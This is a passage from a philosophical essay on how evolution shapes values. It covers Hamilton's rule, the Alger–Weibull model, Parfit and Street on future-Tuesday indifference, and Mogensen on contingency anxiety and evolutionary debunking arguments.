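where *c* is what the help costs the helper, *b* is what the recipient gains, both measured in offspring, and *r* is how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, because a sibling has an even chance of having inherited a copy of the same rare gene from the same parent. For first cousins it is 1/8.

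Suppose a bird that shares food has 0.2 fewer offspring on average, and the recipient has 0.5 more. If the recipient is her sister, the recipient's gain multiplied by their relatedness (0.5) is 0.25. This is more than the 0.2 the bird loses, so the gene for sharing spreads. If the recipient is her cousin, their relatedness is 0.125 and the result is about 0.06, so the gene dies out.

The rule doesn't depend on anything specific to life on Earth, so it should hold wherever organisms pass on inherited differences to their young. But it can favour killing a sibling, so evolved creatures would not necessarily love their families. A gene for eating a full sibling can spread if the eater gains more than half of what the sibling loses.

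*The Unimagined Good* (Nielsen, 2026) collects examples of both outcomes. The strongest embryo in a sand tiger shark's womb eats its siblings. In some spiders, the mother's body breaks down after her young are born, and they eat her alive. Most people would find the shark's behaviour horrifying in a family, and the spider's looks like the utmost devotion, but both can satisfy Hamilton's rule with different costs and benefits.

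Many animals also never have a chance to help a relative. Two of Crook's octopuses laid eggs in her laboratory and spent the rest of their lives brooding them. This is normal for octopuses, so an octopus never knows its mother. If octopuses could reflect on their values, they might think it obvious that they should die for their eggs and be puzzled by the idea of owing anything to a sister.

### Acting as one would want others to act

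Much human cooperation takes place between people who are not close relatives. The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull asked what preferences selection would favour in such dealings. In *Homo Moralis* (2013), they considered a large population whose members meet in pairs and can't see each other's preferences. They found that selection favours individuals who act to maximise

(1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*).

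Here π(*x*, *y*) is the payoff, in fitness, to someone who does *x* when her partner does *y*, and π(*x*, *x*) is what she would get if her partner also did *x*. The weight κ runs from 0 to 1. At 0, she considers only her own payoff, given what her partner is doing. At 1, she considers only what would happen if everyone acted as she does, which resembles Kant's categorical imperative.

Selection sets the weight equal to how often members of a rare type meet each other. Imagine a rare new type that does *x* in a population where everyone else does *y*. Suppose its members meet their own type a fraction σ of the time, perhaps because relatives stay close together, and otherwise meet someone doing *y*. Their average payoff is then (1 − σ) × π(*x*, *y*) + σ × π(*x*, *x*), which is the same expression with σ in place of κ. If individuals already choose whatever maximises this payoff, no newcomer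 can do better. The weight is 1/2 for siblings and 0 for strangers who meet at random, since a rare type would then almost always meet someone doing *y*.

A prisoner's dilemma shows the effect of the weight. Each of two people can help the other, which lowers the helper's payoff by 1 and raises the other's by 3.

| | Partner helps | Partner doesn't help |
|---|---|---|
| You help | 2 | −1 |
| You don't help | 3 | 0 |

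Whatever the partner does, helping costs you 1. If both of you help, each gets 2, and if neither does, each gets 0. The advantage of helping is therefore

−1 × (1 − κ) + 2 × κ = 3κ − 1,

which is positive when κ is more than one third. Siblings, with a weight of 1/2, will help each other, and strangers who meet at random won't.

Hamilton's rule gives the same threshold here, since 3*r* is more than 1 when *r* is more than one third. In other situations the two can give different results. Suppose two sisters need a fire, which is worth 3 to each of them. One load of wood is enough, fetching it lowers the payoff of whoever goes by 1, and each must decide without seeing what the other does. Suppose also that one sister expects the other to fetch wood. A second load would help neither of them, so if she merely added half of her sister's payoff to her own, she would stay at home. If she had Alger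 and Weibull's preferences with a weight of 1/2, she would compare a payoff of 2 for fetching with (1/2 × 3) + (1/2 × 0) = 1.5 for staying, and would go. She would go because there would be no fire if both stayed at home, even though she expects her sister to fetch wood.

This result makes Vallström's claim that evolved agents tend to converge on cooperation look too simple. The formula may apply on other planets, but the weight depends on how a species lives. If a species' young drift across an ocean before settling, they might mix so thoroughly that the weight is close to 0. Purely selfish individuals can also cooperate if they expect to deal with each other again, so cooperative behaviour may be more widespread than cooperative values. Alger and Weibull also assume that preferences are hidden. If others could see that someone would take revenge however much it harmed her, they might leave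 her alone, and selection could favour vengefulness instead.

The formula also doesn't describe sympathy, because it contains no term for the partner's payoff or pain. An agent could follow it perfectly and be indifferent to her partner's pain, as long as that pain didn't affect what she would get if everyone acted as she did.

### Darwin's hive-bees

In *The Descent of Man* (1871), Charles Darwin argued that different ways of life could produce different duties. If people were raised under exactly the same conditions as hive-bees, he wrote, unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

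In autumn, worker bees stop feeding their brothers and drive them out of the hive to die. Hamilton's rule can explain this. The males have no more young queens to mate with that year, so feeding a brother brings almost no benefit, and he eats honey that the colony needs for the winter. Human brothers are worth more to their sisters because they can keep having children, and helping with hers, for decades.

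Darwin thought that any social animal with human intelligence, bees included, would gain some sense of right and wrong, because it would feel a conflict between its lasting social instincts and its passing desires, and would regret giving in to the desires. A worker bee that spared her brother out of pity would be ashamed afterwards. On this view, intelligent social species are quite likely to evolve a conscience, but what they consider right varies with how each species lives. Street uses lions and social insects to make the same point about variation. The likelihood of such variation doesn't settle whether it should trouble humans.

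### One's own pain and everyone's

Almost everyone cares about stopping their own pain, and selection readily explains why. Many people also think that suffering is bad whoever has it, including strangers on other continents, animals and people not yet born. Selection explains this much less easily. Hamilton's rule gives a reason to favour relatives, and the weight in Alger and Weibull's model falls to 0 for strangers who meet at random.

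One explanation is that concern for strangers is a misfire of concern that evolved for relatives and partners. Animals can't easily evolve innate knowledge of who their relatives are, so they rely on cues such as growing up together. For most of human history, the people within earshot were mostly relatives or long-term partners, so a tendency to be upset by any nearby crying would have worked well enough. A photograph of an injured child thousands of miles away now triggers the same response, much as cake triggers a taste that evolved for fruit. This explains why seeing one suffering child moves people more than reading a report about a million, but not why some people are moved by the report.

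Selection might also have favoured wider concern because it improved people's reputations. If people choose kind partners, it helps to be kind, and the most convincing way to seem kind may be to care sincerely about everyone. This predicts that people will be most generous where others approve. Nielsen's account of people who gave a kidney to a stranger fits the prediction only partly. Joyce Roush, an American nurse who did so in 1999, received many awards. But in 1971 a psychiatric journal reported that the idea struck people as "impulsive, suspect, and repugnant". The businessman Zell Kravinsky arranged his donation in 2003 largely in secret because his wife strongly opposed it, and he came close to divorce. A disposition that usually improves a person's reputation could still occasionally cause this kind of harm, but such cases make the explanation less convincing.

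De Lazari-Radek and Singer attribute impartial concern to reason instead. Kravinsky's own argument appealed to reason. He had read that about one kidney donor in 4,000 dies from the operation, and concluded that refusing a kidney to someone who would otherwise die meant valuing his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's. If reason leads people to impartial concern, then any sufficiently intelligent species might arrive at it, as it would arrive at Pythagoras's theorem. However, the argument persuades only people who already care whether the stranger dies. Someone who doesn't care could accept the arithmetic and still value his own life at 4,000 times a stranger's, or infinitely more.

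Nielsen treats wider concern as a product of moral imagination, which people develop and then pass on. In 379 CE, Gregory of Nyssa, a bishop in what is now Turkey, gave the first known outright condemnation of slavery in a sermon. Every large civilisation with surviving records had kept slaves, and almost everyone ignored him. Nielsen estimates that about 1,200 years passed before others rediscovered the idea and slowly began to act on it. He leaves open whether such ideas are discoveries or inventions. If they are inventions that depend on particular people and on luck, we have little reason to expect other evolved agents to arrive at the same ones.

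The historical record doesn't settle the matter. The Chinese philosopher Mozi argued for impartial care about eight centuries before Gregory's sermon, and neither tradition seems to have learned it from the other. That counts against the idea that wider concern was a single lucky invention. But both men and their audiences belonged to a species that had evolved to feel for family and neighbours. Their agreement suggests that humans can develop impartial concern from those feelings in more than one way, but it is much weaker evidence about a species that evolved with different feelings.

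The explanations are also compatible. Selection could have produced a sympathy that responds to more than it was selected to respond to, arguments could have led people to drop the limits they placed on it, and teaching could have preserved the result. In that case, other species would need both the sympathy and the arguments to share this concern for suffering. Intelligent descendants of a solitary, octopus-like animal might hate pain, enjoy exploring and risk their lives to guard their eggs. They could follow every step of Kravinsky's reasoning without being motivated to act on it. Humans who think that all suffering matters would still have to take these creatures' suffering into account, even though the creatures would see no reason to do the same for humans.

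## Whether values with a contingent origin are arbitrary

If octopuses had intelligent descendants that felt nothing for strangers, those descendants might find human sympathy as strange as humans find the duties of Darwin's bees. A nurse who thinks about such creatures may conclude that her concern for her patients' pain is arbitrary, because she might not have had it if her ancestors had lived differently. She could mean several things by "arbitrary", and the facts about evolution support some of them much better than others.

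### Three meanings of "arbitrary"

An event can be arbitrary because nothing caused it. On the usual reading of quantum physics, nothing makes a radioactive atom decay at noon rather than at one o'clock. A choice can be arbitrary because there was no reason for it, as when a donkey always chooses the left one of two identical bales of hay. A rule can be arbitrary because it is no better than the alternatives. Driving on the right would have worked just as well in Britain as driving on the left, even though the British custom has a long history and each driver has an excellent reason to follow it, since everyone else does.

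If evolution explains a value, that value has a cause, even if it spread by genetic drift, meaning chance differences in which animals bred.

People can have a reason for a value even if evolution explains why they hold it. In 1961 the biologist Ernst Mayr distinguished proximate causes, which operate within an animal's lifetime, from ultimate causes, which lie in its evolutionary history. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, stresses that the two don't compete. The assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand and Europe's network of military alliances can both explain why war broke out in 1914. Suppose a nurse gives a patient morphine because he is in agony. Evolution helps to explain why his agony moves her, but his agony is still her reason. If somebody keeps asking her why agony matters, she will eventually have no further reason to give. But every chain of reasons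 ends somewhere, including those in arithmetic, so this doesn't set her values apart.

It is harder to say whether her values are better than the alternatives. Mogensen gives the example of a whale's tail, which lies flat, while a fish's tail stands upright. The whale's tail is flat because whales descend from land mammals that ran by bending their spines up and down, and selection adapted this movement to swimming. We can call the direction of the tail arbitrary because we know what the tail does for the whale and that an upright one would do it equally well.

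To say the same of sympathy, we need a standard for values. If a value is better when it comes closer to a truth that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, we need to know what that truth is, and we can't learn that from biology. If a value is better when it survives criticism by a person's other values, sympathy is better than indifference for most humans, though it might not be for another species. If a value is better when it helps people live together peacefully, historians could compare societies to find out whether sympathy does. The facts about evolution are the same under each standard, so we can't use them to choose one.

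### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Street thinks the nurse's reasons are real even though they depend on her history. On Street's constructivist view, humans who had evolved differently would have had different reasons, but this doesn't make people's actual reasons any less real. Street has also written that people have similar reasons only because they happen to start with similar values.

On this view, someone with bizarre but perfectly coherent values, such as Caligula, is making no mistake. Parfit imagined a man who seems to be a counterexample. The man cares equally about all of his future, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would rather have agony on Tuesday than mild pain on Monday, even though he knows that pain hurts just as much on a Tuesday as on any other day and that he will be the one who feels it.

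In an interview with the philosophy journal *Cogito*, Parfit (1995) compared this imaginary attitude with the common tendency to put off an ordeal even when we know that waiting will make it worse. He thought that we have a reason not to wait, because the ordeal will be worse, and that the delay itself is no reason to wait, because it won't make the ordeal "any less painful, or any less ours". Selection may well explain why people favour the near future, since an animal that could be dead next week has more to gain from eating today. If Parfit is right, an attitude can have a good evolutionary explanation and still be unreasonable.

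Street replied in a 2009 paper, *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. According to Chappell's blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Street thinks the man looks much less irrational once we imagine him in detail, and she describes two ways of doing so.

In one version, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he doesn't care about the next day, so he books an agonising operation for it, but on Tuesday he cares as much as anyone would and tries desperately to cancel. It is almost as if a different person took over his body every Tuesday. His behaviour may then seem wrong because of how one of these people treats the other, rather than because either of them reasons badly.

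In the other version, he is still indifferent when Tuesday comes. Street calls this man Indy and supposes that some odd evolutionary history gave him a regular psychological cycle. Every Tuesday he feels detached from his pain, like a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals. He doesn't suffer in the ordinary way, so it seems sensible for him to have his operations then.

Chappell objects that Indy is the wrong example, because he prefers Tuesday's pain on account of its feeling different. If he were locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that he no longer minded pain and work out that it was Tuesday. To test indifference to Tuesdays as such, we need to imagine a man whose pain feels the same every day and who disregards some of it only because of the date.

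Chappell separates the two with a choice. A machine could give Indy moderate suffering on Wednesday, or intense suffering on Tuesday while making him believe it was Wednesday, so that he couldn't detach himself. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he is being sensible, but he cares about suffering on Tuesdays after all. If he chooses Tuesday, he no longer seems reasonable.

This shows that Indy is too easy a case, but it doesn't show that the stranger man is making a mistake. Street might reply that pain, as she defines it, includes an urge to end it, so the man has at least one attitude that opposes his choice while the machine is running. He may therefore be incoherent, in which case Street can criticise him by his own standards. To be coherent, he would have to value his policy about Tuesdays so deeply that he would stand by it even as he screamed. Street would have to say that such a man has no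 reason to choose Wednesday. Many people will find this incredible, though he is so unlike anyone they have met that it is hard to know how far to trust their reaction.

### What the man may be missing

Parfit would say that a person who doesn't care about his future agony still has a reason to avoid it, and that he is missing a truth that he is able to see. Farnam Street's *Does Anything Matter*, a blog post that summarises Parfit's view, compares this truth with the fact that 1 + 1 = 2.

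Parfit thought that theories based on people's desires can't explain why a man who doesn't care about next Tuesday has a reason today to prevent his agony then. If his reasons depend on what he wants today, he has no such reason, and careful thought may not give him the desire he lacks. A defender of these theories could say that the desires he will have on Tuesday also count, but she would then have to explain why he should take account of desires he doesn't have yet. If nothing he now cares about gives him a reason to do so, the requirement to count them doesn't come from his present attitudes, and she has moved some way towards realism. Street can avoid this by accepting that the man has no reason today to prevent the agony.

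Realists have to explain what sort of mistake he is making, since he might be excellent at logic and medicine and can predict exactly how much the operation will hurt. They can answer that a person can be wrong about reasons without being wrong about anything else, just as someone can be bad at arithmetic and good at geography.

Some philosophers argue that a man who doesn't care about his suffering on future Tuesdays is missing a truth that doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes. Their main evidence is that he seems so obviously wrong. This is weak evidence, because selection would have made him seem wrong to us whether or not there was such a truth. An animal that took no care on one day in seven would probably die on that day, so nearly all surviving animals that can plan will care about every day.

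### Acting without an outside warrant

Yudkowsky thinks people should act on their values without waiting for something outside humanity to approve them. One of his readers went further and imagined God announcing that he had made another species, far more moral than humans, and was letting them invade Earth because a supernova was about to destroy their planet. The reader said he would be the first to join the resistance, however morally superior the invaders were.

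A realist can reply that this shows what the reader would do, but not what he should do. For example, a father may hide his guilty son from the police even though he knows he should turn him in.

In *Realism, Objectivity and Evaluation*, Clarke-Doane makes the stronger argument that even the facts about what people ought to do don't settle what to do. *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) uses the example of a visit to Moral Twin Earth, a planet invented by the philosophers Terence Horgan and Mark Timmons. Its inhabitants use moral words much as we do, but their words refer to different facts. Suppose that a visitor ought, in our sense, to treat a sick man against his will, and that in the inhabitants' sense she ought to leave him alone. Even if she knows both facts, she still has to decide which to act on.

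If this is right, the nurse would gain less than she hopes from learning that human values matched an independent standard, because she would still have to decide whether to follow that standard or another. A realist will answer that she has nothing left to decide, because asking what to do is the same as asking what one ought to do. This reply is convincing if only one set of facts counts as facts about what one ought to do, but less so if the inhabitants' facts are as real as ours and guide them as well as ours guide us.

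If people hold their values without outside justification, it is also an open question how much they should mind if their descendants have different ones. Hanson did not share Yudkowsky's alarm at this prospect. One grandmother may want her grandchildren to be kind, while another may want them to get whatever they come to want. Both wishes have a contingent human history, so their contingency is no reason to prefer one over the other.

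Some antirealists try to make values less dependent on history. Christine Korsgaard thinks that anyone who reasons about what to do is committed to Kant's categorical imperative, and that duties to other people follow from it. If she is right, even Caligula has a reason not to torture people, whatever he wants. Street denies that reasoning about what to do commits anyone to much.

A more modest aim is to find reasons that apply to every social creature. These would cover lions and bees, if they could reflect, but not every possible species. *The Politics of the Self* imagines creatures called Anchorites, who have nothing to do with one another. Humans urgently need shared rules to live together, but such rules are not an important good for the Anchorites. Since a species' history determines whether it is social, reasons that depend on being social are contingent too.

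### Contingency anxiety

A woman is offered places at two universities, studies economics at one of them, and comes to believe that minimum wages cost jobs. She later notices that most people who studied at the other university believe the opposite. She realises that she would probably agree with them if she had gone there, and begins to doubt her view. Mogensen (2016), in *Contingency Anxiety and the Epistemology of Disagreement*, calls this kind of unease contingency anxiety. He argues that if it gives people a reason to doubt their beliefs, that reason comes from the evidence that disagreement provides.

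Disagreement can be a strong reason to become less confident. Suppose that two friends each work out in their heads what they owe for dinner. Each is right 90% of the time, and they get different answers. Before they compared answers, there was a 9% chance that only the first friend was right, the same chance that only the second was, and a 1% chance that both were wrong. If two wrong answers hardly ever agree, the chance that the first friend is right is now 9/19, or about 47%. She should be much less confident than before, even if she has found no mistake in her sums.

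Philosophers call people epistemic peers if they seem equally well qualified to judge something. In *Disagreement as evidence*, Christensen (2009) describes how sharply philosophers differ over how much confidence a person should lose when a peer disagrees.

In his thesis, Mogensen applies this to evolution. He thinks that arguments like Street's, which depend on moral truth having played no role in selection, fail, but that a different argument succeeds because human morality, like a whale's tail, reflects accidents of ancestry. Suppose humans had evolved to be more like lions, and one of these men believed he should kill his rivals' young. The nurse believes he shouldn't, but he is as intelligent as she is and has reflected just as carefully. They disagree because they have different ancestors, and descending from apes doesn't seem to make anyone a better judge of morality. So perhaps she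 should treat him as a peer and become much less sure of her own view.

Mogensen considers two difficulties for his proposal and argues that it can deal with both. The first is that in some cases nobody actually disagrees, as here, where the lion-like man doesn't exist. The second is that if disagreement is what matters, learning about the accidents behind a belief may seem to add nothing.

An economist might hold her view of minimum wages because she accepted an offer from one university rather than another. Her view would be no better supported if a flood had killed everyone who studied at the other university, so it can't matter much whether anyone is still alive to disagree. When someone does disagree, she can normally suppose that she has noticed something they missed, but that is harder to believe once she learns that the difference comes down to which offer she accepted.

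The best reply is that the nurse has no grounds for treating the lion-like man as a peer. The friends at dinner know that they are equally good at sums because they have checked many earlier bills with a calculator. Nobody has checked his moral judgements or hers in that way. She can assess how good his moral judgement is only by using some moral beliefs, and judged by those beliefs, he is badly wrong. Similarly, if her friend said that his half of an £80 bill was £900, she wouldn't split the difference.

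A defender of Mogensen would object that the nurse is using the disputed belief to dismiss the man who disputes it. Christensen points out that philosophers disagree about whether people must set aside their own reasoning about a question when they judge how far to trust someone who disagrees. If the nurse has to set aside everything she believes about morality, she can't show either that the man is a worse judge than she is or that he is as good a judge. Whether she may keep her belief then depends on whether basic judgements need outside support, as it did in the dispute about lotteries.

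The worry is more serious when two species agree about most things. A human species whose mothers have eight babies at a time might hate cruelty, keep their promises and love their children, but think parents owe less to a sickly child than we do. The nurse would trust their judgement on almost everything else, so she can't easily dismiss it here. She also knows that the difference comes from family size, so she has good reason to be less certain about exactly how much parents owe each child.

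She has much less reason of this kind to doubt that her own agony is bad for her. Almost any evolved creature that could feel agony would want its own to stop, so few would disagree with her. Their agreement isn't strong evidence for her view, since selection would have produced it whether or not she was right.

Antirealists can also respond by denying that creatures with different values always disagree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we can treat a dispute about what to do as a dispute about whether a claim is true, but that "we should do it" and "I should do it" are different claims. If the lion-like man says that he has a reason to kill an infant, and the nurse says that she has none, Street can hold that both are right. *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) compares views like hers to etiquette. Nobody thinks that the history of table manners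 shows our beliefs about good manners to be mistaken, because different attitudes would have made different manners correct. But even if the man and the nurse are both right, they will be in conflict if they meet beside the infant's cot, and she will try to stop him.

### Keeping and dropping evolved values

A judge discovers that she gives harsher sentences on mornings after her basketball team has lost. She should correct for this, but only because she already thinks that basketball has nothing to do with what a defendant deserves. But a mother who learns that hormones helped to start her love for her baby probably has no other value that would make her distrust love with such a cause, so she has no reason to give it up. In both cases the origin of an attitude matters only if the person has some further value that makes it matter.

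Philosophers have offered debunking arguments against particular values, including the wish to see wrongdoers suffer. Suppose that people evolved to be angry with cheats because their anger discouraged cheating. A man wants to punish an embezzler who is dying and can't cheat again, and nobody else will ever hear about the punishment. If he has always defended punishment because it prevents crime, learning where his anger came from may help him see that he wants a punishment his reasons don't support. But if he believes that wrongdoers deserve to suffer even when it does no good, the evolutionary story alone won't change his mind.

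A value also isn't worth keeping just because it evolved. A husband who defends his jealousy as natural has at most explained why he feels it. His wife can accept the explanation and still ask him to stop reading her letters, and he may agree because he cares more about her trust.

A person who rejected all of her values at once would have no basis for choosing new ones. Dale and Saad point out that debunking arguments are nevertheless arguments for drastic changes to human values. They warn that anyone convinced by such an argument, including an AI system designed to share human values, might make those changes even if the argument was unsound.

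People also change values by teaching their children. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses C. S. Lewis's book *The Abolition of Man*, which imagines a generation with the power to decide what all later generations will value. Lewis contrasts two Roman fathers who teach their sons that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. One is passing on what he believes is true, while the other doesn't believe it but finds it useful for his son to. Lewis compares the first to a grown bird teaching a young one to fly, and the second to a poultry-keeper. He thinks that without objective value, people who shape others' values can only impose whatever they happen to want, as the poultry-keeper does.

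Carlsmith thinks Lewis has identified a real danger if realism is true, because people who don't believe in objective value might stop looking for it. But he complains that Lewis never seriously considers what would follow if realism were false. Even then, parents would not have to resemble the second father. A mother who doubts that objective values exist can teach her son not to torment the cat, and she can do it for the cat's sake rather than her own.
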